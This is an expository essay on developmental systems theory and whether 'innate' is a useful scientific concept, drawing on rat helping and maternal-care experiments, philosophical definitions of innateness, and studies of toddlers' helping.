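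Oyama's hardest claim to grasp is that information arises during development. An older dispute helps explain it. Preformationists thought that an organism's form already exists in the embryo and only has to grow, and one early modern drawing shows a tiny person folded up inside a sperm. Their opponents, the epigenesists, thought that form emerges through interactions among simpler parts. Oyama regards the "genetic programme" as a modern version of preformation, with a description of the person in place of the tiny person. In a passage quoted in *The Innate Plasticity of Bodies and Minds* (Meunier and Reynaud, 2017), she argues that comparing the genome to a blueprint takes development for granted more than it explains it. In her view, a stretch of DNA or a change in temperature makes a particular difference only to a system in the right state to respond to it, and the same cause may make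 another difference later, or none.

This leads to the most disputed claim, *parity* between genes and other causes. Griffiths complains that people who say "both genes and environment" still sort all causes into two groups and then treat genes as the ones that explain things. Griffiths and Gray argue that any general reason for giving genes a special status, such as that they carry information or that natural selection shaped them, also applies to some causes that are not genes. They do not deny that DNA and a warm nest do different things. Meunier and Reynaud describe parity more strongly, as the claim that all developmental resources have the same significance.

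Their best example is sex determination. In mammals, a Y chromosome carries information about sex in the sense that a biologist who finds one can predict that the embryo will be male. In many reptiles, the temperature of the egg carries information about sex in the same sense. If males and females are equally common, either cue removes one *bit* of uncertainty, the amount in a coin toss.

Natural selection has shaped both the relevant part of the Y chromosome, which it favoured for its effect on sex, and the behaviour of reptile parents, some of which build nests of rotting vegetation that keep the eggs within a suitable temperature range. A history of selection therefore doesn't show that only genes carry information in a richer sense. A defender of genes might point out that the embryo's genes determine how it responds to warmth, which is true, but a Y chromosome also has its effect only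 if the rest of the embryo is ready to respond to it. The example refutes the idea that only genes can carry developmental information, but it leaves open whether genes carry more of it, or a different kind, in other cases.

### Which rats a rat will free

Studies of animals helping each other provide a test closer to kindness. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut in a clear plastic tube, whose door a rat could open only from outside. Each free rat had a one-hour session every day for 12 days. If it had not opened the door after 40 minutes, the experimenter opened it halfway. Some free rats were tested with the same cagemate every day, and others with a new stranger of their own strain each day. A rat counted as an "opener" if it freed a trapped rat on two days running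 and at least three times in all.

Every free rat was a male of the white Sprague-Dawley strain. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawleys or black-and-white Long-Evans rats.

| Free rat's company before the test | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain | Cagemate of own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Own strain | Stranger of own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
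| A Long-Evans cagemate | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A Long-Evans cagemate for about two weeks, then own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Long-Evans foster family from birth | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Long-Evans foster family from birth | Stranger of own strain | 1 of 8 |

The fostered rats make it very hard to argue for an inborn preference for one's own kind, although the first three rows alone look like evidence for one. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues moved these Sprague-Dawley pups into Long-Evans litters within about a day of birth, and most were separated from any other Sprague-Dawley by the end of the first week, before their eyes opened. As adults, they freed strangers of the strain that had raised them and mostly ignored strangers of their own. The one exception had spent 11 days with another Sprague-Dawley pup, longer than any of the others, and was the only one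 whose eyes had opened by then.

Each fostered group had only eight rats, so the comparison between them is fragile. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.04 from a chi-square test, but Fisher's exact test, which is better for such small samples, gives about 0.12. The evidence is stronger across all the rows together, because rats freed familiar strains far more often than unfamiliar ones throughout the study. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and those that opened the door took about eight days to learn how, instead of four or five. No pups were fostered within their own strain, so we can't tell whether fostering itself or the foreign strain made the fostered rats more anxious. But fostering alone cannot easily explain the difference between the two fostered groups, because both were fostered.

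Later experiments, some by the same researchers, only partly support this finding. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, six of eight adults freed a cagemate and none of eight freed a Long-Evans stranger, which fits the earlier result. But in *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) found that six of eight adolescents freed rats of a strain they had never lived with. Oddly, only four of 13 adolescents learned to free their own cagemates. So adolescent rats do not need to know a strain before they will help it, and the preference for familiar strains appears as they grow up.

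There is also some doubt about what the preference is for, because opening the door both frees the other rat and gives the opener its company. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviews 80 studies and notes that some researchers suspect rats in such tasks are after contact or food. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) used a divider to keep the rats apart after the release. About as many rats then freed Long-Evans strangers (four of eight) as cagemates (five of eight), and no rat learned to open an empty tube. A moderate preference could go undetected in groups this small, and the rats with strangers opened the door less consistently from day to day. But Ruzal and colleagues also tested 56 Long-Evans rats of both sexes, and again found no clear difference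 between cagemates and strangers of the other strain.

If that result holds up, living with a strain may mainly change which rats an adult rat wants to meet, while its readiness to end another rat's distress may depend much less on which rat is distressed. This is the difference between helping behaviour and concern, which the 2014 experiment could not separate.

Lehrman would have recognised the fostering study as a deprivation experiment. The researchers raised rats without the company of their own strain, and when these rats were tested as adults in an arena where rats could meet, helping towards that strain had mostly failed to develop. But every fostered rat had a mother, littermates and later a cagemate, so we can't tell from this study whether a rat that had never had a companion would have opened the door for another rat.

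### How daughters come to resemble their mothers

Rat mothers differ a good deal in how much they lick and groom their pups. This care for offspring is much narrower than kindness, but researchers have tracked it across generations in unusual detail. The daughters of mothers that lick a lot tend to lick their own pups a lot, and someone who knew only this would probably attribute it to genes.

Champagne, Weaver and colleagues (2006), in *Maternal Care Associated with Methylation of the Estrogen Receptor-α1b Promoter*, separated genes from upbringing by *cross-fostering*, or exchanging pups between mothers. They began with 100 females and recorded what each mother was doing 125 times a day for the first six days after birth. They then chose 15 mothers that licked their pups much more than average and 15 that licked them much less, and bred them again. Within 12 hours of the new births, they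 moved four pups from each fostering litter to another mother. Some pups of low-licking mothers went to high-licking ones, and vice versa. Others moved between two mothers of the same kind as a control, which the fostering study with trapped rats lacked.

When the daughters grew up, Champagne and colleagues measured the activity of the gene for an oestrogen receptor in the medial preoptic area, a brain area that rats need for maternal behaviour. Daughters born to low-licking mothers but raised by high-licking ones were indistinguishable on this measure from daughters that high-licking mothers had raised themselves. Daughters born to high-licking mothers but raised by low-licking ones resembled the daughters that low-licking mothers had raised themselves.

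They also proposed that licking affects the receptor gene through *methylation*, in which cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to DNA. The tags don't alter the DNA's sequence, but they often make a gene less active. The grown daughters of low-licking mothers had more methylation in the region that controls the receptor gene, and a protein that helps activate the gene bound less to that region. But Champagne and colleagues compared only five or fewer animals of each kind for this part, and these had grown up with their own mothers, so the work fits the idea that licking changes the tags but does not prove it. Better evidence comes from another gene, which affects how rats respond to stress. In *Epigenetic programming by maternal behavior*, Weaver, Cervoni and colleagues found that differences in this gene's methylation emerged in the first week of life, lasted into adulthood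 and reversed when the pups changed mothers.

Champagne and colleagues measured a receptor in the fostered daughters but did not report how much those daughters licked. For the behaviour, they relied on earlier work such as *Nongenomic Transmission Across Generations of Maternal Behavior and Stress Responses* (1999), in which Francis, Diorio and colleagues used cross-fostering to argue that mothering passes from mother to daughter by a route other than the genes.

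Developmental systems theorists have a wider view of inheritance that includes a mother's licking, which her daughter receives as reliably as her mother's DNA. Meaney (2001), in *Maternal Care, Gene Expression, and the Transmission of Individual Differences*, reports that stress on a mother strengthens the patterns of care that make her pups more reactive to stress. The pup thus develops in a way that may suit a harsh environment before it has explored anything beyond the nest. This fits badly with Lorenz's two sources of information, because the pup, unlike the water flea, has not sampled the danger itself, and its DNA sequence has not changed.

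Meaney also describes how much the effects of early experience depend on context. Rat pups separated from their mothers for three to 15 minutes a day grow up less reactive to stress, while pups separated for three hours a day grow up more reactive, so the direction of the effect depends on how long the separation lasts. Lower reactivity is not always better either. In one experiment, the more reactive rats had greater resistance to an induced disease of the nervous system.

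### Objections to parity

If everything that affects development belongs to the developmental system, researchers may never finish describing one. Critics asked whether Elvis Presley belonged to the developmental system of everybody whose taste in music he influenced. Griffiths and Gray answer that a system includes the resources whose recurrence over generations explains why the trait exists. Having a thumb has an evolutionary explanation, for example, but having a scar on it does not. Elvis's influence on someone's taste is like the scar, so he is not part of the system. By the same test, the rats' developmental system includes companions of some kind but not a researcher who swaps litters.

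Parity also doesn't require anyone to study all causes at once. Champagne and colleagues varied the mother, kept housing and food the same, and got a clear answer about one factor. The objection is stronger as a complaint that the theory gives researchers no guidance on where to look. A geneticist who suspects that a trait depends on genes knows what kind of experiment to run next, but someone who hears that a trait emerges from an entire system still has to work out which parts to study.

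A more serious objection is that causes differ in how finely they control their effects. The philosopher James Woodward compares a radio's switch with its tuning dial. Both must be in the right position for a listener to hear the news. But the switch only turns the radio on or off, while the dial selects among many stations, so the dial is the more *specific* cause. Another philosopher, Kenneth Waters, applied this kind of distinction to genes. A bacterium needs both DNA and an enzyme that copies it to make RNA. Without the enzyme there is no RNA, but a change in the DNA sequence produces a correspondingly different RNA. Waters concluded that biologists have a good reason to single out DNA, and that anyone who treats all the necessary causes alike overlooks that reason.

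Griffiths and several colleagues responded by measuring specificity. Suppose an experimenter could set a cause to each of its possible values equally often. The measure is how much this would reduce the uncertainty about the effect:

specificity = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, measured in bits, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the setting of the cause. A switch that turns a radio on or off scores one bit, and a dial with eight stations scores three.

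In animals and plants, other factors besides DNA help determine which proteins a cell makes. Cells often cut up an RNA copy of a gene and join selected pieces, a process called splicing, so one gene can produce different proteins. One fruit-fly gene, *Dscam*, has 38,016 possible versions, so the factors that determine which version is made could have up to about 15 bits of specificity. Griffiths and Karola Stotz argue on such grounds that specificity is spread over the cell and not confined to DNA. The philosopher Marcel Weber replies that DNA still has far more specificity than the other factors. He has a point, since a stretch of only 1,000 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, which is 2,000 bits.

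Which of them is right depends on the alternatives we count, because specificity, like heritability, is relative to a range of variation. Nearly all of those sequences have never existed. DNA explains most of why flies and mosquitoes make different proteins. But within a single fly, practically every cell has the same *Dscam* gene, so the DNA sequence accounts for none of the difference between the versions in two nerve cells.

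In any case, these figures concern RNA and proteins, which are many causal steps away from helping. Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that genes can code at most for the order of amino acids in a protein, not for the protein's further effects. Similarly, Nixon's order to cover up the Watergate burglary ended his presidency, but he did not order that outcome. Even if DNA is the most specific cause of a receptor's structure, something else may be the most specific cause of whom a rat sets free.

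In the fostering experiment, the strain of a rat's companions worked more like the dial. Rats that had lived with Long-Evans rats freed Long-Evans rats, and rats that had lived only with Sprague-Dawleys mostly freed Sprague-Dawleys. Food and air worked like the switch, since every free rat needed them to open the door at all. Licking is harder to classify because Champagne and colleagues picked mothers from the two extremes, and comparing extremes cannot show whether a cause works like a dial or a switch. So Woodward and Waters are right that causes are not all alike, but the distinction between specific and unspecific causes does not match the distinction between genes and environment.

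### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The modest conclusion is that no trait comes from genes alone. Hardly anyone disputes this, and even nativists such as Chomsky never supposed that a child could acquire language without being exposed to it. Developmental systems theorists also usefully show that non-genetic causes can be inherited, can carry information and can have quite specific effects, so researchers should not treat the environment as mere background to the genes.

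Even if all causes interact, it is still useful to distinguish what an animal learns from what it does not, and what is there before an experience from what the experience adds. Some readers draw the much stronger conclusion that these distinctions are useless, but this does not follow from the interaction of causes. Companions and temperature are both environmental causes, but the rat learned something and the turtle did not. Saying so does not require claiming that genes produced either outcome by themselves.

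Meunier and Reynaud argue that plasticity, the capacity of an organism to develop differently in different conditions, needs specific resources that the organism already has, some of them genetic. They infer this from the case of a goat that a zoologist described in 1942. The goat was born with paralysed forelegs and learned to walk on its hind legs. After it died, the zoologist found that its hip and spine were shaped more like those of two-legged mammals, and that it had tendons other goats lack. Its genes had not fixed the shape of its hip. But it grew the new tendons by the same processes that grow tendons in any goat, and it could not have adapted without those stable processes.

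The rats needed such resources too. A Sprague-Dawley rat could learn whom to free from living with Long-Evans rats only if it could already, in some form, notice what its companions were like, remember it and respond differently to a stranger that resembled them. These abilities may themselves have needed a warm nest, a mother's licking and much else to develop.

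## Can "innate" be defined so that it picks out one thing?

Patrick Bateson counted six meanings of "innate" in 1991. By 2006 he and Matteo Mameli had collected 26 definitions. They wanted to know whether scientists could adapt this everyday idea as physicists had adapted "force", gradually changing its ordinary meaning until it suited physics.

### From 26 definitions to eight

Some definitions of "innate" exclude every trait, or nearly every one. If an innate trait is one that an organism hasn't acquired, only what is already in the fertilised egg qualifies, because every other trait appears later. If it is one that develops from genes alone, nothing qualifies. Other definitions include every trait, because genes influence all traits and each trait is unaffected by some change in the environment. Human limbs, for example, grow the same, as far as anyone knows, however much television the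 mother watches during pregnancy.

Mameli and Bateson rejected several more definitions because they rely on ideas that are just as unclear, such as "genetic information" or "normal development". Defining "normal" as "common" doesn't help. If everybody took Prozac, taking it would be normal, and the euphoria it produced would count as innate. They also rejected high heritability as a definition, because heritability depends on who else is in the population.

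Mameli and Bateson tested the eight remaining definitions on nine traits. The table restates the definitions in plainer words and shows what they concluded about four of those traits.

| An innate trait ... | Infant's smile | Osprey's fishing | Phenylketonuria | Belief that water is a liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appears reliably at a particular stage of life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| would differ only in environments to which the species is not adapted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
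| comes neither from a mechanism that evolved to fit traits to circumstances nor from an environment to which the species is not adapted | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| is something on which many useful features depend ("generative entrenchment") | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not really |
| has an evolved mechanism that protects its development | Yes | Partly | No | Not really |
| has an evolved mechanism that keeps it unchanged afterwards | No | No | No | Yes |
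| is typical of the species | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| spread because natural selection acted on genetic differences | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |

An adaptation can be learned. Each osprey, for example, needs long practice to learn to snatch live fish from the surface of the water. Suppose a mutation once helped some ospreys learn this more readily, so they ate better and left more young. Fishing would then be an adaptation that every osprey still has to learn. Children's helpfulness could be like this, so evidence that natural selection favoured it would not show that children don't learn it.

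Of the nine traits, grooming in rats met all eight definitions, the belief that the Earth is round met none, and five traits clearly met only three or four. These counts don't show how often traits in general meet some definitions but not others, because Mameli and Bateson picked examples on which the definitions disagree.

### Arguing from one property to another

Bateson had already complained that people treat evidence for one meaning of "innate", such as early appearance, as evidence for another, such as resistance to change. Smiling appears early but changes a great deal, while food preferences depend on experience at first but are hard to alter once formed.

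Paul Griffiths and his colleagues compare "innate" to "tonk", a deliberately defective logical connective invented by the philosopher Arthur Prior. Its rules let someone infer "P tonk Q" from any statement P, and then infer any statement Q from "P tonk Q". "Innate" isn't nearly so permissive, but it can be misused in a similar way. Someone learns that a trait is typical of a species, infers that it is innate, and then infers from that that it must have a function.

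Mameli and Bateson think evolutionary psychologists often work out which mental traits would have helped people survive and reproduce in the Pleistocene, then conclude that every normal person develops those traits today. Applied to kindness, the argument would be that concern for others helped our ancestors, so modern children will reliably develop it. But natural selection may have favoured concern without protecting its development. Or it may have protected that development only against the hardships of the Pleistocene, and children now grow up in very different conditions.

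A theory held by the late nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann would have justified such inferences. He believed that only the hereditary material in the germ cells could make development stable, and that natural selection could modify only traits that came directly from this material. If he was right, adaptations had to develop stably. Biologists now know that the environment can also make development stable, which removes this reason for expecting adaptation and stable development to go together.

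### Do the properties cluster?

The inferences would still be fairly safe if the properties usually occurred together, whatever the reason. Biologists define a species by interbreeding, similarity or ancestry, but for most animals these definitions pick out the same groups. Mameli and Bateson suggest testing whether innateness is similar by counting how many of the properties each trait has and plotting the results for a large number of traits. If most traits had nearly all of the properties or hardly any, researchers could keep a rough distinction between innate and non-innate traits. If the curve were flat, they should drop it. Mameli and Bateson had no such data, and they allow that the properties might cluster in insect behaviour but not in human minds.

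Griffiths thinks we shouldn't assume that properties form a cluster unless we know of a causal process that would hold them together. Mameli calls the alternative a "clutter", and he and Bateson compare it to jade. The word "jade" is used for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which happen to be alike in colour and hardness but have different chemical compositions.

Khalidi (2015), in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, argues that in the study of cognition the properties do cluster, and he lists nine. An innate capacity can develop from very little information, needs no learning, appears early, develops in many environments, withstands disturbances, and exists in every culture. It also works without help from other mental systems, resists alteration by them, and often has a critical period for its acquisition. Khalidi thinks these properties are causally linked, some strongly and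 others weakly, rather than all produced by one mechanism. For example, a child who needs little information to acquire a capacity has no need to learn it, and so can acquire it sooner.

His best examples concern how animals and people reorient themselves. Chicks raised in circular, rectangular or C-shaped cages were equally good at reorienting themselves by the geometry of their surroundings. In another experiment, children aged 18 to 24 months were turned around in an unfamiliar room until they were disoriented. They used only the room's shape to reorient themselves, whereas adults also used other cues. The chick results suggest that this ability develops in varied surroundings, and the results from the children suggest that it works separately from much of their other knowledge.

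For other abilities, much of Khalidi's evidence is that a successful group of developmental psychologists regularly infers one of these properties from another. Critics of "innate" object to these very inferences, so showing that psychologists make them doesn't address the objection. Khalidi also leaves out three properties that many people associate with innateness: being present at birth, being an adaptation and being the same in everybody. So even if his nine properties cluster, a psychologist who finds that concern appears early can't infer that natural selection favoured it. His account is mainly about capacities that carry information, such as recognising objects. Concern for another person is partly a motive, and he gives no evidence that motives follow the same pattern.

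Nicholas Shea argues that the properties are especially unlikely to cluster in humans, because people inherit culture as well as genes. Khalidi gives the example of reading and writing, which might reach every culture and develop very reliably even though people acquire them by imitation. He replies that innateness can be real even if some cultural traits resemble innate ones, just as jadeite is a real mineral although nephrite looks like it. That is fair, but the resemblance still makes it hard to tell which traits are innate. Finding that toddlers in every culture show concern wouldn't settle whether concern is innate, because parents in every culture might be passing it on.

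### What people call innate

A scientist who defines "innate" precisely may still slip back into the everyday meaning. Griffiths and his colleagues ran their birdsong studies partly to find out what that meaning is. They suspected that people call a trait innate when they think it expresses the inner nature of the species, and that people treat fixity (developing the same way in any surroundings), typicality and function as signs that it does.

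Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a bird's song was innate. Samuels (2016) reports in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry* that fixity affected their answers most, followed by typicality, while function had no significant effect in two of the three studies. When the researchers asked in a follow-up whether the song was "in its DNA", function mattered more than typicality. Together the three features explained 46% of the variation in answers about DNA but only 16% in answers about innateness, so the theory leaves most of what people mean by "innate" unexplained.

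Samuels and Joshua Knobe tested whether learning affects how innate people judge a trait to be. They told 60 Yale students about a bird that starts navigating by the sun after about four hours in sunlight. Some students read that the bird needed this time to learn how the sun's position relates to the time of day, and others read that the light activated a region of its brain. The average innateness ratings were 4.7 and 5.1 respectively, which did not differ significantly, even though scientists usually take it for granted that learned traits are not innate.

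Values did affect the answers. In one experiment, 20 students read that almost everybody's genes lead them to develop an unnamed "Trait X" as long as their parents sometimes treat them decently, or as long as their parents sometimes treat them badly. Just about everyone develops the trait either way, but the average rating was 4.6 with decent treatment and 2.7 with bad treatment. In another story, a baby had a rare genetic condition, and its mother's milk would give it either extraordinary mathematical ability or a serious disability. People were more willing to call the ability innate than the disability.

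Knobe and Samuels then put these three stories to 6,549 people online, including 1,506 who said they were researchers. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scientists answered the birdsong questions, but Samuels says they answered the questions about these stories.) Some participants saw one version of each story, while others saw both and had to say whether the difference was relevant.

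| What the two versions said | Ratings from people who saw one version | Ratings from people who saw both |
|---|---|---|
| Trait X follows decent treatment / bad treatment | 4.10 / 3.48 | 3.92 / 3.79 |
| Milk causes an ability / a disability | 4.56 / 3.90 | 4.62 / 4.33 |
| Bird's brain region is activated / bird learns | 4.75 / 4.61 | 5.3 / 4.2 |

Researchers' answers followed much the same pattern as everybody else's. Samuels concludes that scientists use the everyday concept of innateness, not a separate one of their own, and filter out its odder effects when something draws their attention to them.

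According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the effect of values is that people tend to call morally good behaviour innate more readily than bad. But these stories varied whether a trait was useful to its owner and whether parents had behaved decently, not whether the trait itself was good or bad behaviour. The parents' behaviour is still closely relevant to kindness. If kindness develops in almost every child whose parents are sometimes decent, and suspicion in almost every child whose parents are sometimes unpleasant, people will probably be readier to call the kindness innate, although the evidence is the same for both. The bias is modest. In the large study, decent treatment raised the average rating for Trait X by about 0.6 points, a third of the gap among the first 20 students.

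### Attempts to repair the word

Philosophers have proposed many stricter definitions. André Ariew's is based on *canalization*, the buffering of a developmental outcome against certain disturbances. The biologist C. H. Waddington, who introduced the idea, pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball into the next one. For Ariew, the better development protects a trait against changes in the environment, the more innate the trait is. He can therefore distinguish protected traits from merely universal ones, such as having gut bacteria, which practically everybody picks up from outside.

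Ariew ranks birds by this standard. A bird that sings its species' song after growing up in silence has a more innate song than one that must first hear some song. That song is more innate than one a bird has to learn from a tutor of its own species. Griffiths and Edouard Machery reply that real birds are harder to rank. Male brown-headed cowbirds sing much the same song whatever other males sing, whereas song sparrows depend heavily on what they hear from other males, so the cowbird's song looks more innate. But females' reactions during courtship affect a male cowbird's song much more than they affect the songs of most sparrows, and by that measure the order is reversed. Elizabeth O'Neill suggests always naming the environmental factor, so that the cowbird's song is innate with respect to other males but not with respect to females. This is accurate, but a biologist could just as well say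 that other males don't affect the song and leave out "innate".

Samuels's own proposal is *psychological primitiveness*. A trait is innate if it develops in the normal course of things and psychology cannot explain how a person acquires it, although biology might. This preserves the link between "innate" and "not learned" without requiring a definition of learning. The condition about normal development is meant to exclude the effects of brain injuries. Ritchie's *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?* discusses a harder case from Khalidi. Depression is fairly common in adolescence and may have a purely biological explanation, such as low serotonin, yet few people would call it innate. Samuels can fairly say that every science relies on some idea of normal conditions, but this doesn't tell us whether adolescent depression is part of normal development.

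Khalidi prefers to define an innate capacity as one that is *triggered*, meaning that it tends to develop from input containing much less information than the capacity itself. This suits Chomsky's argument about grammar, and it doesn't depend on what is normal. If an animal develops an ability even after a very strange upbringing, that is especially good evidence that the ability is innate. The visual system is a difficult case for this definition. Early in a mammal's development, spontaneous bursts of activity in the retina help sort the connections from the two eyes into separate layers of a relay station in the brain. The layers seem innate, but the outside world has provided no information. Khalidi could count this as the poorest possible input, but then it is odd to say that the environment triggered anything.

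Ron Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg focus instead on the process that produces a trait. They call a process *closed* if it can lead to only one outcome or very few. On their view, an innate trait develops in all normal environments and comes from a closed process. This correctly excludes the belief that water is a liquid, which nearly everyone acquires, but by a process that could have led to countless other beliefs. The Prozac example, which Mameli and Bateson used against other definitions, is a problem for this one too. If everybody took a drug that could affect mood in only one way, the resulting mood would come from a closed process in what had become the normal environment, so it would count as innate.

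*Innateness as genetic adaptation* (Cofnas, 2017) revives Lorenz's 1965 idea that an innate trait fits its environment because of inherited information. Lorenz overlooked culture, which also builds up useful information over generations, so Cofnas restricts "innate" to traits whose information comes from natural selection acting on genes. The definition works well for behaviour that is partly learned. Infants of 6 to 18 months grab most things within reach and often put them in their mouths, but they are much warier of plants. They generally won't put a plant in their mouths unless they have seen an adult eat that kind. Cofnas would say that the infants' caution and their readiness to watch adults may be innate, but their knowledge of which plants are edible is not.

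An obvious objection to Cofnas's definition is that it excludes genetic diseases, since they are not adaptations. He replies that geneticists don't call them innate either. In the *Journal of Medical Genetics*, he found 44 relevant articles that used the word, and only one came close to describing a genetic disease as innate. But 33 of these were about the immune system, where "innate immunity" is a fixed technical term, so they are weak evidence of what scientists mean by "innate" elsewhere. In almost half of the other 11, the word referred to genetic differences between people, which is not what Cofnas means by it.

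Gualtiero Piccinini and Robert Northcott say that a trait is innate to the degree that its causes were inside the organism when the organism came into existence. This definition counts genetic diseases as innate, and it gives no special status to genes, since an egg contains much else. But it makes innateness depend heavily on whether a cause arrived before or after that moment. If a drug that deforms an embryo's limbs entered the egg just before fertilisation, the deformity would be largely innate, but if the drug entered just afterwards, the deformity would not be, even if the limbs developed in exactly the same way.

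Ritchie thinks most of this effort is unnecessary and defends what he calls the minimal conception, that "innate" means "not learned". In his view, psychologists who argue over innateness all accept that children start with some unlearned abilities, because otherwise they could not learn anything. They disagree about whether these abilities include many specialised learning systems or only a few general ones, so they just need a word for what a child has not learned.

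Ritchie doesn't offer a full theory of learning either, only two conditions that any learning must meet. It must take in something from the environment, and it must follow some rule for generalising from what it takes in. The bursts of activity in the retina fail the first condition because they come from inside the animal, although the connections change according to a rule that also describes some learning. In *Xenopus* tadpoles, what the animal sees drives the same kind of development, so Ritchie suggests that the tadpoles may largely learn to see with two eyes.

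Rat mothers' licking is a harder case for Ritchie. It reaches the pup from outside, so it meets the first condition. But if it works by altering the chemical tags on the pup's DNA, the pup does not seem to generalise from anything. The way a daughter later treats her own pups would then be unlearned, and so innate, even though it would depend on which mother raised her. Ritchie could reply that "innate" applies only to the kinds of process that psychologists contrast with learning, which is how he excludes brain damage. But he leaves psychologists to say which processes those are, and licking seems a reasonable candidate.

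His definition is the clearest of the seven, partly because so little follows from it. He accepts that unlearned traits develop in many different ways and probably don't form a natural group. Toddlers' concern could be innate in this sense without being universal, an adaptation or hard to change.

### A toddler's concern, by four definitions

A toddler sees another child fall and cry, and looks distressed on the other child's behalf. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we knew how this concern develops:

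- Toddlers who have had ordinary affection show it whether or not anybody teaches or praises them, but severely neglected toddlers do not.
- Affection acts on the growing brain rather as licking does in rats, and the child draws no lessons from it.
- Natural selection favoured parents who responded to their own infants' cries, and toddlers' concern for other people is a side effect.

| Definition | Is the concern innate in this story? | What researchers would need to find out about real toddlers |
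|---|---|---|
| Canalization (Ariew) | Yes with respect to teaching, no with respect to neglect | Which differences in upbringing affect concern, and how much |
| Triggering (Khalidi) | Probably, if affection contains little information about other people's needs | How much a child could learn about those needs from being looked after |
| Genetic adaptation (Cofnas) | No, because selection did not favour it | Whether selection favoured this concern or something else that produces it |
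| Minimal conception (Ritchie) | Yes, because nobody learns it | Whether children generalise from their own experiences of care |

Suppose the story is the same except that toddlers notice that somebody comforts them when they cry, and they generalise from this to other people who cry. Under Ritchie's definition the concern is now learned, and under Khalidi's it is probably no longer innate, since being comforted is quite informative. Cofnas's verdict stays the same because the evolutionary history has not changed. So does Ariew's, because the same children end up with the same concern.

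Psychologists cannot yet reach any of the four verdicts about real toddlers. They still disagree about whether toddlers feel this kind of concern at all. Even if they agreed that it appears by a certain age, they would not have any of the information in the last column.

### Dropping the word or leaving it alone

Griffiths, Machery and Stefan Linquist would drop "innate" from scientific theories but leave it in everyday speech, where people still say "in the blood" without expecting a scientist to investigate it. Psychologists have warned each other about the word's ambiguity since the 1890s, with little effect. A new technical definition would also have to compete with the everyday concept, which scientists seem to share. Bateson advised saying what one means, even if it takes more space.

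Fiona Cowie would keep the word "innate" as it is. She points out that research can flourish with vague concepts, and that Chomsky's work on language, which relied heavily on innateness, has been very productive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that psychologists in the United States and England published over 600 articles and books on instinct between 1900 and 1920, and few people cite them now. A large literature can therefore be a poor guide to progress. But the comparison doesn't show that linguists would have done better without the word, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that.

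Khalidi also wants to keep the word "innate", and compares it to "heat". Until the eighteenth century, scientists used "heat" for two things they had not yet distinguished, temperature and what he calls kinetic energy. If you combine two cups of water at the same temperature, the energy adds up but the temperature does not change. Scientists kept "heat" for the energy and taught people the difference. This worked because they agreed on what the word would mean. With "innate", they would have to choose among at least seven proposals, which conflict even in the case of an imaginary toddler whose whole history we know.

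Dropping the word "innate" might make little difference to research. In 1999 two psychologists, Smith and Baillargeon, published opposing articles about whether it is useful to look for innate knowledge in infants. Their colleague Elizabeth Spelke noticed that they had run closely parallel experiments. Cofnas thinks this shows that Smith was using the concept without the word. If so, psychologists can also study children's concern for others without the word, by asking whether that concern develops in children who have had little comfort, or whether children generalise from the comfort they have had.

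The word "innate" can do more harm outside research. The people in Knobe and Samuels's study mostly corrected for their values when they saw both versions of a story side by side. A parent who reads in a newspaper that kindness is innate sees only one version, and may well conclude that a child will become kind no matter how people treat them.

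## What does the development of helping in infants and toddlers show?

Psychologists who think children are naturally helpful often start from experiments in which an adult drops something. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published the best known of these in 2006, as *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*. In their experiment, 24 eighteen-month-olds watched an adult run into ten kinds of trouble. In one task he dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it. In another he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Nobody rewarded the children for helping, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. The children were less likely to hand an object back if he had thrown it down on purpose.

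According to Dahl and Paulus, fourteen-month-olds will hand over a dropped object, but unlike some eighteen-month-olds, they rarely open a cabinet for somebody or put a fallen book back on a stack.

### The case for a natural tendency

Warneken, in *Precocious Prosociality*, argues that toddlers' helping is too flexible to be a drilled routine. In one experiment, an adult struggled to open a box, unaware that the toy he wanted was no longer inside. Eighteen-month-olds fetched the toy from where it really was instead of helping him with the box. In another, an adult asked three-year-olds for a cup that had a hole in it, and they gave her an intact one. These children were working out what the adult wanted, and no parent could have rehearsed every such case with them.

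Children also help people who give no sign of needing it. Warneken describes an experiment in which cans rolled off a table without their owner noticing. From the age of two, children reliably brought them back, but not in a matched situation where nobody needed the cans. Aime, Broesch and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds*, studied helping in rural villages in Vanuatu, where children helped an experimenter more often when her intentions were obvious than when they were ambiguous. This suggests that children outside industrial cities also keep track of what other people are trying to do, though the study included only nineteen children, aged two to five.

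The finding on rewards is probably the most cited evidence against the idea that adults train children to help. Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy for helping. These children later helped less than children who had received praise or no response. Warneken concludes that children often help because they want to, and that rewarding them can weaken this motive. He adds that toddlers will climb over obstacles or leave an enjoyable game to help, that they help when their parents are out of the room, and that children under five don't seem to care whether anyone is watching.

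All this is good evidence about what motivates a toddler at the time of the test, but much weaker evidence about how the toddler came to be that way. A child who helps a stranger without praise may have had a great deal of praise at home in the preceding months. A motive can also be intrinsic even if it was learned. Many adults play the piano for pleasure and would enjoy it less if they were paid by the hour, but they all had to learn the piano.

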